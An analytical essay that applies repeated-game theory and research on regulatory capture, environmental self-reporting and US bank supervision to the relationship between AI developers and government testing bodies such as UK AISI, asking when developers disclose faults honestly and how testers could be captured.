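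Full honesty is one such outcome for a developer and a testing body. In another, the developer reports problems that cost it little and keeps quiet about expensive ones, and the testers accept this because they prefer some access to none. An arrangement in which the testers are lenient with the developer in return for continued access can also be stable. The mathematics does not show which of these outcomes will occur, so the fact that the relationship is repeated establishes only that developers could be honest, not that they will be.

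The outcome depends on what each party expects of the other, and early rounds probably shape those expectations strongly. A testing body that accepts three days of access the first time will find it harder to ask for thirty later.

Small changes in patience can also have sudden effects. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With a discount factor just below one half, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. At one half, lasting cooperation becomes possible, along with many other patterns. A developer under growing pressure from competitors might therefore behave well for years and then stop abruptly, with no change in the agreement or in the people who run it.

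### When the evidence is unclear

In the simple model, testers accuse a developer only when it has hidden something. In practice, they see results that could have an innocent explanation. For example, the configuration problem in the GPT-5.5 tests would have looked the same to UK AISI whether it was a mistake or an obstruction.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a cartel with this difficulty. Its members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a fall in the price could mean that someone is cheating or that customers are buying less. The cartel can still hold together if its members respond to any price below a certain level by competing hard for a set period before returning to the agreement. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out when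 weak demand pushes the price below that level.

The same logic makes honesty harder to sustain between a developer and its testers. Suppose the testers become suspicious in 10% of rounds even when the developer has hidden nothing, hiding a fact adds *q* to this risk, and the testers end the relationship whenever they become suspicious. With the values in the top row of the table, the highest cost at which the developer does better by being honest drops from 2.37 to 1.61. If *c* is 1, the value of the relationship to an honest developer also falls, from 8 rounds of benefits to about 4.

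Testers could suspend the relationship instead of ending it, as Green and Porter's cartel does. But a milder punishment deters less. Even with no false alarms, a three-round suspension supports honesty only up to a cost of about 0.98.

In an equilibrium like Green and Porter's, the testers have to punish a developer they believe is probably innocent, because hiding facts becomes safe if they let every ambiguous case go. I doubt many officials would want to defend suspending such a developer to a minister. Better evidence is a more attractive remedy. Logs of which version the developer supplied, or a second test after release, would help the testers distinguish accidents from concealment and be severe only when they are fairly sure.

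### Would the testers really end access?

The model also assumes that the testers will carry out their threat, which is the only sanction available to a testing body without legal powers. If they do, they lose access to the developer's next AI model, which may be more dangerous than the one the developer was dishonest about. Their government loses early warning, and their staff lose the work they were hired to do.

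A central requirement of Fudenberg and Maskin's proof is that punishing must be in the punishers' own interest, so the strategies include a further threat against any player who fails to punish. This works in their model, but it is less clear who would punish a testing body for forgiving OpenAI or Anthropic.

The two sides can also bargain after a developer is caught hiding a fact. The developer might apologise and offer more access next time, and the testers would have good reason to accept. But a developer that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from being caught, so skilled investigators do little to deter it. If the testers carry out their threat in only one case out of five, a detection probability of 0.5 deters no better than 0.1 would if they always carried it out, and the limit on *c* falls from 2.37 to 0.76.

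Working with several developers may give testers a reason to be tough. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces possible competitors in one town after another. In any one town, a price war costs the store more than sharing the market. But if competitors see even a small chance that the store prefers a price war, the store can profit by fighting the early ones to deter the rest. A testing body could likewise give up access to one company's model to keep the others honest.

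This works only if the other developers know what happened. They learn nothing from a dispute and suspension that are both kept confidential. Secrecy about the agreements therefore also hurts the testers, because it prevents them from building a reputation for enforcing the terms.

Testers can also punish a developer in ways that hurt themselves less than leaving the agreement would. They could spend longer testing the developer's next model, demand more documents or, if their agreements allow it, say publicly that the company withheld something.

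### Honest about small things

A tester who has received ten honest reports from a developer will naturally trust the eleventh. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines when this is wise. In it, a listener has to decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain and can be judged only by conduct. The informant may be a friend who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy who gains when the listener makes a mistake.

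Part of Sobel's result supports long-term voluntary agreements that no contract enforces. A record of accurate and useful information builds trust, and trust is valuable, so even an enemy has reason to tell the truth for a while. But the enemy tells the truth in order to be believed later. When a matter is important enough, the enemy does better by deceiving, even though this destroys the trust.

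Suppose disclosure usually costs a developer 0.5 and the other values are those in the top row of the table. Honesty pays easily, and the relationship is worth 9 rounds of benefits. The developer then finds a fact that would cost 10 to disclose, perhaps because it would have to withdraw a product that half its customers depend on. Losing the relationship from the next round onwards costs only 8.1, so the developer will hide the fact even if it is certain that the testers will find out.

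The testers can't predict this from the developer's earlier honesty. If they started out thinking the developer was equally likely to be trustworthy or merely patient, ten honest reports about minor faults should not change that estimate, because both kinds of developer would have made those reports. The testers can tell the two apart only from a disclosure that a merely patient developer would have avoided.

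The published record provides little evidence that meets this standard. It consists mostly of faults that the testers found themselves, many of which the developer could fix before or soon after release. Even when Anthropic restructured its safeguards in 2025, it was responding to a jailbreak that the testers already knew about. The most informative case would be a developer volunteering a fact that the testers were unlikely to find, then delaying a profitable release because of it. The joint work of 2025 and the system cards of 2026 do not describe such a case.

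Testers can reduce the risk by increasing their reliance on a developer in steps, so that they find out early if it cannot resist a moderate temptation to be dishonest. This would catch impatient developers, but a patient developer would pass every step and wait for a larger temptation.

### The last round and the decisive round

Repetition encourages honesty only if there is a next round. If both sides know the current round is the last, the threat to end the relationship is empty, and the developer will hide any fact whose disclosure would hurt it.

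Knowing the end date also weakens honesty in earlier rounds. With the values in the top row of the table, the limit on *c* is 0 in the last round, 0.45 in the round before it, 0.81 with two rounds to come and 1.11 with three. It approaches 2.37 only when the end is far away.

Even these figures assume that the testers would still punish dishonesty. If in the last round they would rather have a partly honest developer than no access, they will forgive anything they discover in the round before, so the developer has no reason to be honest in that round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Selten's chain store likewise has no reason to fight in the last town, hence none in the second-last, and in the end it fights nobody. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, considers discounting, uncertain end dates, infinite repetition and advance commitments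 as possible solutions to this paradox, and finds none of them satisfactory.

People do cooperate in long but finite relationships, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge. Kreps and Wilson explain that a little doubt about the other side's motives can be enough to make a reputation worth having until near the end. This is only limited comfort, because Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a theorist can get almost any outcome from a finite game too, by choosing what kind of odd behaviour the players suspect in each other.

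AI developers and governments do not know when their relationship will end, but their guesses affect the discount factor. If a developer's own discount factor is 0.9 and it thinks the agreement has only a 56% chance of surviving until its next model, it will act as if the factor were 0.5. The limit on *c* then drops to 0.45. A government that keeps changing its testing body's mandate may therefore weaken developers' incentive to be honest with that body, even if every agreement stays in force.

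A round can also be decisive without being the last. A developer might believe that its next model will put it permanently ahead of its competitors, or that the company will fail unless the model sells. Later rounds then matter little to the developer, which lowers *d*, and a delay costs it the most, which raises *c*. Both changes at once push it towards concealment. I don't think any argument from repetition solves this problem, and a model with such large consequences for its developer is probably also one whose faults matter most to everyone else.

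### Sanctions that escalate and rewards for confession

Scholars of regulation have studied similar problems with agencies that have more enforcement powers. In 1984, the political scientist John Scholz described enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A company can comply or evade, and an agency can apply its rules flexibly or to the letter. Each is tempted to exploit the other's goodwill, but both are worse off when the company evades and the agency is strict than when the company complies and the agency is flexible. Scholz proposed that the agency be flexible with companies that comply, turn strict when a company evades, and relax again once that company reforms.

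Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the idea in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew enforcement as a pyramid. An agency starts at the base with persuasion and, if the company keeps resisting, moves up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the base, because the company can see the harsher penalties above. They also warned about agencies with a single drastic sanction. Such a sanction is out of proportion to most offences, so the agency rarely uses it and companies learn to ignore it.

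A voluntary testing body can persuade a developer or end the agreement, but it lacks the middle levels of the enforcement pyramid. The smaller punishments described above would fill part of that gap, and threatening a warning followed by a short suspension would be more credible than threatening to end the agreement immediately.

An agency can encourage confession by reducing the penalty for it, as well as by punishing concealment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell 1991, final version 1994) showed how to do this without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for an offence is 100 and the authorities catch one offender in five. An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay 20 on average. If the fine for those who report themselves is slightly less than 20, offenders will report. The expected fine barely falls, so the law deters about as many people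 as before. The authorities save the cost of finding those who confess, and offenders pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full fine.

The scheme fails if offenders who stay silent would never be caught, because they would then confess only if confessing carried no penalty. Leniency can therefore supplement detection but not replace it. For a testing body, leniency could mean promising not to publish a fault until the developer has had time to repair it. This would lower *c* for disclosure to the tester but delay disclosure to the public.

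### Evidence from American factories

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a large programme of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, the agency reduces or waives the penalty when a company discovers that it has broken an environmental rule, reports the violation, normally within 21 days, and fixes it, usually within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. The discount does not cover the part of a fine that takes back the money a company saved by breaking the rule (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*).

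In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) used the programme to study whether companies that report themselves really police themselves. They concluded that companies that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. The details below come from Toffel and Short (2008), a working paper with the same main title.

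They matched each facility that reported itself with facilities in the same industry that had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This matching was needed because inspectors had often been paying more attention to the self-reporting facilities before they reported. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities under the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had reported themselves. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the report to five years after it.

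After reporting themselves, facilities had 20% fewer one-time releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and ruptured tanks, than the comparison group would suggest. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from a starting average of 1.7. They also received 17% fewer inspections, which the EPA had never promised. Its formal position was that self-auditing did not replace inspections, and one former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat a confession as a "red flag". Inspectors still seem to have rewarded candour, much as the theory of repeated games would predict.

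The averages combine two groups with different results. Toffel and Short found that releases and inspections both fell by 23% among facilities with a clean recent record, but they found no clear change in either among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action. Inspectors could apparently tell which facilities had improved.

This supports the idea that voluntary disclosure can be a reliable sign of good conduct, but it is only indirect evidence about honesty. The study measured what happened after companies disclosed something and could not count what they withheld. Its figures on releases also come from the facilities' own reports to the EPA. Matching on past records does not rule out that companies disclosed after they had already decided to improve.

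Less encouragingly, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. They suggested that some companies might disclose small violations to distract inspectors from larger problems, which is close to what Sobel's theory predicts. *Corporate self policing and the environment* (2006) compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that the authorities had caught breaking the law, and likewise found that companies used it more for reporting failures than for serious emissions or permit violations.

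Rewarding a company with fewer inspections can also make dishonesty harder to detect. If 23% fewer inspections meant a 23% lower chance of detection, the limit on *c* in the model above would fall from 2.37 to 2.05. The relationship would have to become about 16% more valuable to the company to keep honesty as attractive as before. An AI testing body that rewarded a cooperative developer with lighter tests would face the same problem.

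Researchers disagree about how much the fear of inspection drives disclosure. In a study of hazardous waste, *Should you turn yourself in?*, Stafford (2007) found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. But the 2006 comparison of companies found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased the use of the policy. Stafford also found that facilities with good records gained less from disclosing than those with poor ones, the opposite of Toffel and Short's result for air pollution.

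Researchers agree more on what makes companies keep a promise to police themselves. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, Short reports from a study of hundreds of facilities under the Clean Air Act that monitoring companies works better than warning them. The EPA could monitor factories because its inspectors had a legal right to enter them, whereas an AI testing body has to ask the developer for access.

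## How can a long relationship lead to capture, and how would we know?

A testing body that has to ask developers for access has a reason to keep them content before every release. If the body grew lenient over the years, critics would probably call it capture, though the testers might instead be obeying a minister or have learned that a developer's models are usually sound. Telling these explanations apart requires a fairly exact definition of capture.

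### What counts as capture

The classic text on regulatory capture is "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. In ProMarket's (2021) account of his explanation, a few producers with a lot at stake can agree to lobby, pay for campaigns and reward friendly officials with later jobs, while consumers lose because they are badly informed and unorganised. Readers now identify the idea with Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

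In Stigler's account, an industry can control an agency from the start. The political scientist Marver Bernstein thought capture happened gradually, as part of a life cycle he described in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger over some abuse leads to a new law and a new agency, which is zealous in its youth but inexperienced. Then the public loses interest. The mature agency settles into routines and gets on with the companies it sees every day, and in old age it mostly protects their position. The AI testing bodies are about three years old, so on Bernstein's account their conduct today is a poor guide to their conduct in 2040.

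Bernstein drew on a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised against trying to repeal the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that as it aged it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. But Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission went on to do.

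Their own definition is stricter. Regulation has to move away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, consistently or repeatedly, and it has to do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- describe the public interest in terms specific enough that someone could show the description to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
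- show that the industry deliberately pursued the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Stigler recommended the much easier method of finding out who gains from a policy and inferring its purpose from that. But as the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners almost always finds some.

Few cases pass the stricter test. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American agency that controlled which airlines could enter which routes. In Senate hearings in 1975, critics accused it of serving the airlines. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the industry's intent and action hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because they believe scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too often.

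The definition needs some adjustment for AI testers. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for the public interest in the statutes that created an agency's task. A voluntary testing body may have no such statute, but its published aims can be used instead. UK AISI's founding mission was to minimise surprise from advances in AI, so a report that played down a known danger to please a developer would be a fairly clear departure from that mission.

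The kind of capture also matters. Stigler worried about rules that keep new competitors out, such as an expensive testing requirement that only the richest developers could meet. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which the industry makes oversight weaker than the law or the public interest requires. This kind is more likely when the testing body cannot keep anyone out of the market. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the arrangement were abolished or completely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the arrangement's benefits but leaves them positive. A testing body that softened two reports a year but got forty flaws repaired would be weakly captured, so closing it would be a mistake.

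### Correction, political control or capture?

Suppose a government's testers write in a draft report that a model's safeguards failed within hours, but publish only that the safeguards could be stronger. The change reflects honest agreement if the developer showed them that they had attacked an outdated version. It is political control if a minister who was courting the developer's investment ordered it. It is capture if the testers made it because the developer hinted that its next model would otherwise arrive late.

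The last two can overlap. For example, a developer might persuade the minister, who then pressures the testers. This would probably count as capture under the definition above, which covers industry influence on lawmakers as well as on agencies. But an investigator who read only the correspondence between the testers and the developer would miss it.

Protecting an agency from political pressure can also increase its exposure to capture. In Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's (2003) model of the choice between a dependent and an independent agency, independence limits how far a later government can bend the agency to its own preferences, but it also makes capture harder for the current politicians to deter.

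### How companies gain influence

The testers depend on the developer for the model, for versions without safeguards, and for help understanding what they see. A developer can exploit this without threatening anyone. It can answer some questions quickly and others slowly, or supply a polished internal study that saves the testers a month of work but omits an unflattering comparison. Accepting the study is reasonable each time, but after several rounds the developer has chosen much of what the testers know.

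People who can test frontier models have skills that developers want, and a government tester may expect to apply to a developer in a few years. That expectation gives the tester a personal reason not to embarrass the company now, even if nobody there has ever mentioned a job.

Companies often lobby the ministers and legislators who set the testers' budget and mandate, rather than the testers themselves. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models in which companies influence policy by supplying information and others in which they apply coercive pressure. Coercion can work even on officials who want to serve the public, because they can back down when a company threatens political or legal retaliation.

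In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler route that he called cultural capture. Officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, whose status they respect, or whom they know socially. Kwak was writing about bank regulators, but an AI tester might likewise have studied with the developer's engineers, admire their research and meet them at conferences, and so come to share their sense of which risks are serious. Such a tester takes no favours and would sincerely deny being influenced.

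Carpenter and Moss nevertheless hold cultural capture to the same standard of proof as any other kind. If testers drift towards the developers' view through daily contact and nobody planned it, they have not been captured by this definition. This is sensible for assigning blame, but intent matters less to someone who wants to know whether a report is reliable, because unplanned bias distorts the report just as much. It makes sense to look for bias first and ask about intent afterwards.

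### The supervisor who hides a finding

Economists have a simple model of how an overseer and a company can cheat the public together. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes a factory owner who cannot judge the quality of a worker's output. The owner hires an engineer to inspect a sample and report the number of faulty pieces.

If the owner can see every payment among the owner, engineer and worker, the owner can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that lying gains the engineer nothing, and paying the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when the engineer reports few faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In Tirole's simplest case, the reports then become worthless, and the owner would do just as well without an engineer. Tirole expected the secret rewards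 to be mostly something other than money. As evidence, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with the workers they were supposed to report on.

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to regulation. Congress replaces the owner, an agency replaces the inspector, and a regulated company replaces the worker. In the standard version, the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it.

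Suppose an AI tester finds a fault that would cost the developer 10 in delays and repairs if the government heard of it. The developer would pay up to 10 for the tester's silence. But in this example, a favour that costs the developer 10, such as a later job, is worth only 4 to the tester, because it has to look innocent, it comes years later, and the tester could perhaps have found a similar job elsewhere.

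The government can outbid the developer by giving testers a reward slightly above 4, in money or promotion, whenever they report such a fault. If testers find such a fault in one round in five, the rewards cost the government about 0.8 per round. Whether they are worth it depends on how much harm a report prevents.

The government can also reduce how much a developer loses when a fault is reported. If a reported fault led to a short repair period that cost the developer 5 instead of 10, the largest favour it could offer would be worth 2 to the tester, and a reward of just over 2 would be enough. Laffont and Tirole reached a similar conclusion for regulated companies: when capture is a risk, the government should use weaker financial incentives, which leave less for the company and the agency to share. They also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress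 uninformed. An official who controls the evidence can withhold it fairly easily.

### Why the bargain needs repetition

In the example, the developer could break its promise. The tester stays silent this year, but the job offer isn't due for two years. By then the developer already has what it wanted, and the tester can hardly sue over a corrupt promise. Many economists assumed that such bargains hold. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, explained how they can. The agency and the company meet again, and each keeps its side because it wants the next favour. How the relationship develops depends on how patient they and their political masters are, and on what each of them knows. Martimort wanted to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time. His account is close to Bernstein's life cycle, but it attributes the decline to self-interest rather than fading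 zeal.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) presents a model of capture that allows exact figures. A company seeks approval for one product after another. A different expert examines each one for the government, reports any evidence that it is unsafe, and then leaves the agency to look for a job. The company would like the experts to hide bad evidence, and the only reward it can offer them is a better salary after they leave.

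Let *u* be the chance that a product is unsafe, *h* the chance that the expert can hide the evidence, and *G* the company's gain from approval. The company promises to pay a lenient expert *w* more than the salary available elsewhere, and its discount factor is again *d*. If it breaks its promise, it saves *w* at once, but later experts notice and report honestly from then on.

Leniency brings the company *uhG* per round on average. It has to pay *w* after every clean report, including the reports of experts who really found nothing, and clean reports make up a share 1 − *u*(1 − *h*) of all rounds. The company therefore keeps its promise only if

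*w* ≤ [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × [*uhG* − (1 − *u*(1 − *h*))*w*].

Collecting the terms in *w* gives

*w* ≤ *duhG* / (1 − *du*(1 − *h*)).

The table below applies De Chiara and Schwarz's example values (*u* = 0.5, *h* = 0.2 and *G* = 20) at three levels of patience. It also shows the limit for honest disclosure from the earlier model of developers and testers, with a detection probability of 0.5. The two columns come from different models, so only the changes within each column are meaningful.

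| Discount factor *d* | Highest cost at which honesty pays | Largest reward for leniency the company can credibly promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.37 | 2.81 |

In the illustration, the expert loses 0.5 by hiding evidence, when hiding it is possible. A company with a discount factor of 0.2 can't credibly offer enough to make up for that loss, so the expert reports honestly. Capture becomes possible at a discount factor of about 0.23, and a very patient company can promise more than five times what the expert needs.

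The patience that makes a developer honest with its testers can also help the two sustain collusion against the public. The folk theorem allowed for both outcomes, and these models show that the same change in circumstances can make both possible. A stable mandate and a long agreement make concealment less attractive to the developer, but they also make an unspoken exchange of favours safer. Tirole had already remarked that long relationships are "not an unmitigated blessing", and he thought this might explain why some governments regularly move civil servants between posts.

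Rotation would not prevent every form of capture, though. Martimort's model assumes that the same agency and company deal with each other throughout, but in De Chiara and Schwarz's model every expert is new, and capture survives because anyone can see whom the company hires. Later experts notice that lenient predecessors got good jobs and infer that leniency is rewarded, without any conversation that an investigator could discover. A bribe cannot work this way because the next expert cannot know whether the company paid it.

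Early access to models could be an even more convenient reward than a job. A testing body can see whether the next model arrives in good time, and it will still be in a position to return the favour. Nobody has to change employer, so a ban on later jobs would not prevent the exchange.

### Reasons for doubting the pessimistic story

Closeness to industry can also improve oversight. David Salant showed in 1995 that a revolving door can help public utility managers and regulators cooperate, which increases investment. An electricity company hesitates to build a power station if the regulator may cut its prices once the money is spent. A regulator who hopes to work in the industry later has a reason to treat the company fairly, so the company builds. AI developers have a similar worry, since officials could use whatever a developer tells them to justify a harsh order. A tester who hopes to work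 in the industry later might win developers' trust more easily. Whether the public gains depends on what the tester does with the information.

Yeon-Koo Che, also in 1995, considered how hard officials work. The prospect of a job in industry gives them a reason to acquire expertise. Even the possibility of selling leniency can make them look harder for problems, because they must find one before they can offer to overlook it. In an invented example, testers find 30% of serious faults and report them all. With better job prospects outside government, they find 60% but keep quiet about a third of those, so they report 40%. The government then learns more, although its testers are less honest. If the testers were slightly lazier or greedier, it would learn less.

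Actual careers give some support to both sides. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's survey of the evidence, the more accurate credit analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to move to the banks whose securities they rated, but so were analysts who had been unusually generous on particular deals. Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, been tougher enforcers, though those who stayed in Washington tended to be laxer. Brazilian health officials who later joined suppliers had bought at lower prices than their colleagues, while officials who had come from suppliers bought more from their old employers and paid higher prices. We therefore learn little from counting the people who go through the revolving door unless we also know how they behaved and which way they moved.

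A different objection comes from Carpenter's article "Protection without Capture" (2004), which models an uncorrupted regulator deciding when to approve a product. Waiting gives the regulator more information but delays a useful product, while approving a bad one damages the regulator's reputation. The regulator already knows a lot about companies whose earlier products it has examined, so it can decide sooner about their next ones. Familiar companies therefore have an advantage over newcomers that looks just like favouritism.

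The same thing can easily happen in AI testing. Suppose that a serious fault would have a 50% chance of showing up in each week of tests, and that testers stop when they are at least 95% sure a model has none. If they start with a 50% chance of a fault for an unknown developer, they need five clean weeks to reduce it to about 3%. For a developer with a good record, they might start at 10%, and two clean weeks would bring that below 3%. An outsider would see that the familiar developer got less than half the scrutiny, although the testers applied the same standard to both.

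### What an investigator could look for

In that example, the two developers' models are about equally likely to have an undiscovered fault after the tests. If the testers had cut the familiar developer's tests short as a favour, its models would fail more often after release than the other developer's. Comparing failure rates after release is therefore the best single way to distinguish favouritism from learning.

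A study of the US patent office by Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), summarised by De Chiara and Schwarz, shows how capture can be detected. Patent examiners approved more applications from law firms that they later joined. Good examiners may simply have moved to firms with good applications, but the difference shrank considerably when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely, as we would expect if examiners favoured firms they hoped to join. The patents they granted to these firms also received substantially fewer citations, a sign that the examiners had held them to a lower standard.

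Researchers could also check whether testers become more lenient the longer they work with a developer. Shorter tests are weak evidence of leniency, for the reason Carpenter gave, so researchers would have to compare how testers treat work of equal quality. For example, they could remove the developer's name from the records of a finished test and have a second team write up the same results. If the original testers describe the same failures more gently than the second team does, and the gap grows the longer they have known the developer, their experience with its earlier models is a poor justification, because those models have no bearing on what happened in this test.

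Replacing the testers can also help reveal capture. Leniency based on friendship or a shared outlook should fade when a new team takes over, while knowledge recorded in the files should remain. A new team might be stricter only because it is less confident, but that explanation becomes less likely if its extra work finds real faults that the old team had been passing over. If nothing changes, the testers may be impartial, or the industry may be known for hiring lenient testers, which would give each new team the same incentive to be lenient.

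Drafts offer the most direct evidence. An investigator could compare what the testers wrote before the developer saw the report with what they published. UK AISI drafts results reports before a test begins, which should help by recording what the testers meant to report. Softer wording by itself proves little, because developers have reason to point out mistakes that make them look bad but not mistakes in their favour, so even scrupulous corrections will mostly soften a report. The investigator would need to check whether a new fact came with each change. A passage that disappears after a telephone call, with no correction in the file, is harder to explain innocently. The correspondence might also supply the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

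For AI, researchers will probably have to rely mostly on these records, because there are too few failures to compare statistically. The patent study covered fifteen years in which at least six law firms each filed more than 10,000 applications, while UK AISI had tested about 30 models by the start of 2026. If 6% of familiar developers' models failed after release, compared with 3% of newcomers' models, a researcher would need roughly 750 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

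## What do long relationships between banks and their supervisors show?

Bank supervision offers much more evidence on regulatory capture than AI testing does. Federal examiners have visited American banks since the 1860s, thousands of banks go through the same procedure, and enough of them fail for researchers to compare strict supervisors with lenient ones.

### How US bank supervision works

At least one of three federal agencies supervises each bank in the United States: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) or the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is also the central bank. The Fed's Board of Governors is in Washington, and its examiners work for the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Banks with a state charter also have a state supervisor.

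*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes how banks are routinely supervised. Every bank files a financial report each quarter. Examiners visit every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks, to check those figures, read internal documents, review the loans and question the managers. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. The rating is called CAMELS, after the initials. A poor overall rating raises the price of the bank's deposit insurance and can hinder a merger or the opening of a new branch.

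Examiners who find a weakness can ask the bank to fix it or obtain a written promise called a memorandum of understanding, the same name used for the 2024 agreements between AI developers and the US government. If that fails, the agency can order the bank to stop a practice, and it can remove executives or end the bank's deposit insurance. These powers are the middle and upper levels of the enforcement pyramid.

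Agencies assign a dedicated team to supervise each of the largest banks all year, and some examiners have worked in the bank's own offices. The examiners read many of the same reports as the bank's executives and meet the same managers repeatedly. They learn the business far better than someone who visited once a year could, but they also spend more time with the bank's staff than with other supervisors.

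Federal law entitles examiners to see a bank's books and records, and makes it a crime to lie to them. An examiner who wants an internal memo therefore does not have to offer the bank anything in return.

### Why the findings are secret

Outsiders rarely see the results of bank examinations. The agencies treat the reports and ratings as government property, and a bank that published its own rating, even a good one, would break federal rules.

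The main argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that supervision depends on more or less continuous, informal communication, so banks must be open with examiners and examiners must be frank about their concerns. Both might be more guarded if opposing lawyers could later read what they said.

A second argument, specific to banking, is that if the public learned that examiners were worried about a bank, its customers might withdraw their money and bring it down. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* describes a model by the finance researcher Pierre Chaigneau and co-authors in which a regulator does best to withhold details about individual banks in ordinary times, because publishing them could start a run on the weaker ones. In a crisis, the regulator does better to publish them, because depositors and lenders already distrust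 every bank, and showing which ones are sound can calm them.

Secrecy also protects the supervisors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues for more disclosure partly because it would let outsiders judge regulators' competence and give regulators more reason to do well. The law makes banks hand over their records anyway, which weakens the argument that secrecy encourages candour. That argument applies better to unwritten opinions and doubts.

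The Fed already publishes some findings. Since 2009 it has released the results of stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could keep lending in a severe downturn, and the banks continue to supply the data, as they are required to. Hirtle and Kovner's survey of research on supervision concludes that investors learn something new from such disclosures, but that the effects of disclosure are hard to separate from those of changes in supervision and regulation. There is therefore little direct evidence that secrecy makes banks more candid, or that they would stop being candid if more were published.

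### Tough and lenient examiners at the same bank

Researchers cannot simply compare banks under strict supervisors with banks under lenient ones, because banks partly choose who supervises them. In 2007 the large mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal agency after one of its supervisors had begun to scrutinise its property appraisals more closely and another had criticised a risky type of loan. If such a lender later gets into trouble, its new supervisor may have been too lenient, or the lender may have chosen that supervisor because it was already taking risks.

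Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a scheduling rule. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks on a set schedule, so federal examiners should not keep arriving in a bank's worse years. They compared the ratings each side gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The table shows who changed the ratings.

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
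|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners on all six parts of the rating, and most of all on management, which leaves the most room for judgement. As a result, ratings alternately worsened and improved. In banks that started with a federal examination, the average rating worsened by 0.07 of a point and then recovered 0.05 at the next state examination.

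The banks' own reports changed too, showing more overdue loans, lower profits and higher capital when a federal examiner was in charge. The timing of loan defaults is unlikely to have matched the examiners' rotation, so the banks were probably disclosing problems that they had left out in the state examiners' years. Some of the changes began shortly before the federal examiners' turn, which the researchers interpret as window-dressing for the tougher examiners.

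The researchers considered whether banks might disclose more to a friendly overseer. State and federal examiners could be working as a "good cop/bad cop" pair, with banks confiding in the lenient state examiners out of fear of the strict federal ones. The researchers thought this unlikely because state examiners partly undid the federal downgrades, and the gap between state and federal ratings grew when the local economy was weak, which is when a thorough examination would have been most useful.

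States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and the FDIC got less for the assets of their failed banks. This comparison between states is weaker evidence than the one between ratings, since a bad local economy could cause both leniency and failures. But a wider gap between the two supervisors' ratings of a particular bank also predicted trouble at that bank.

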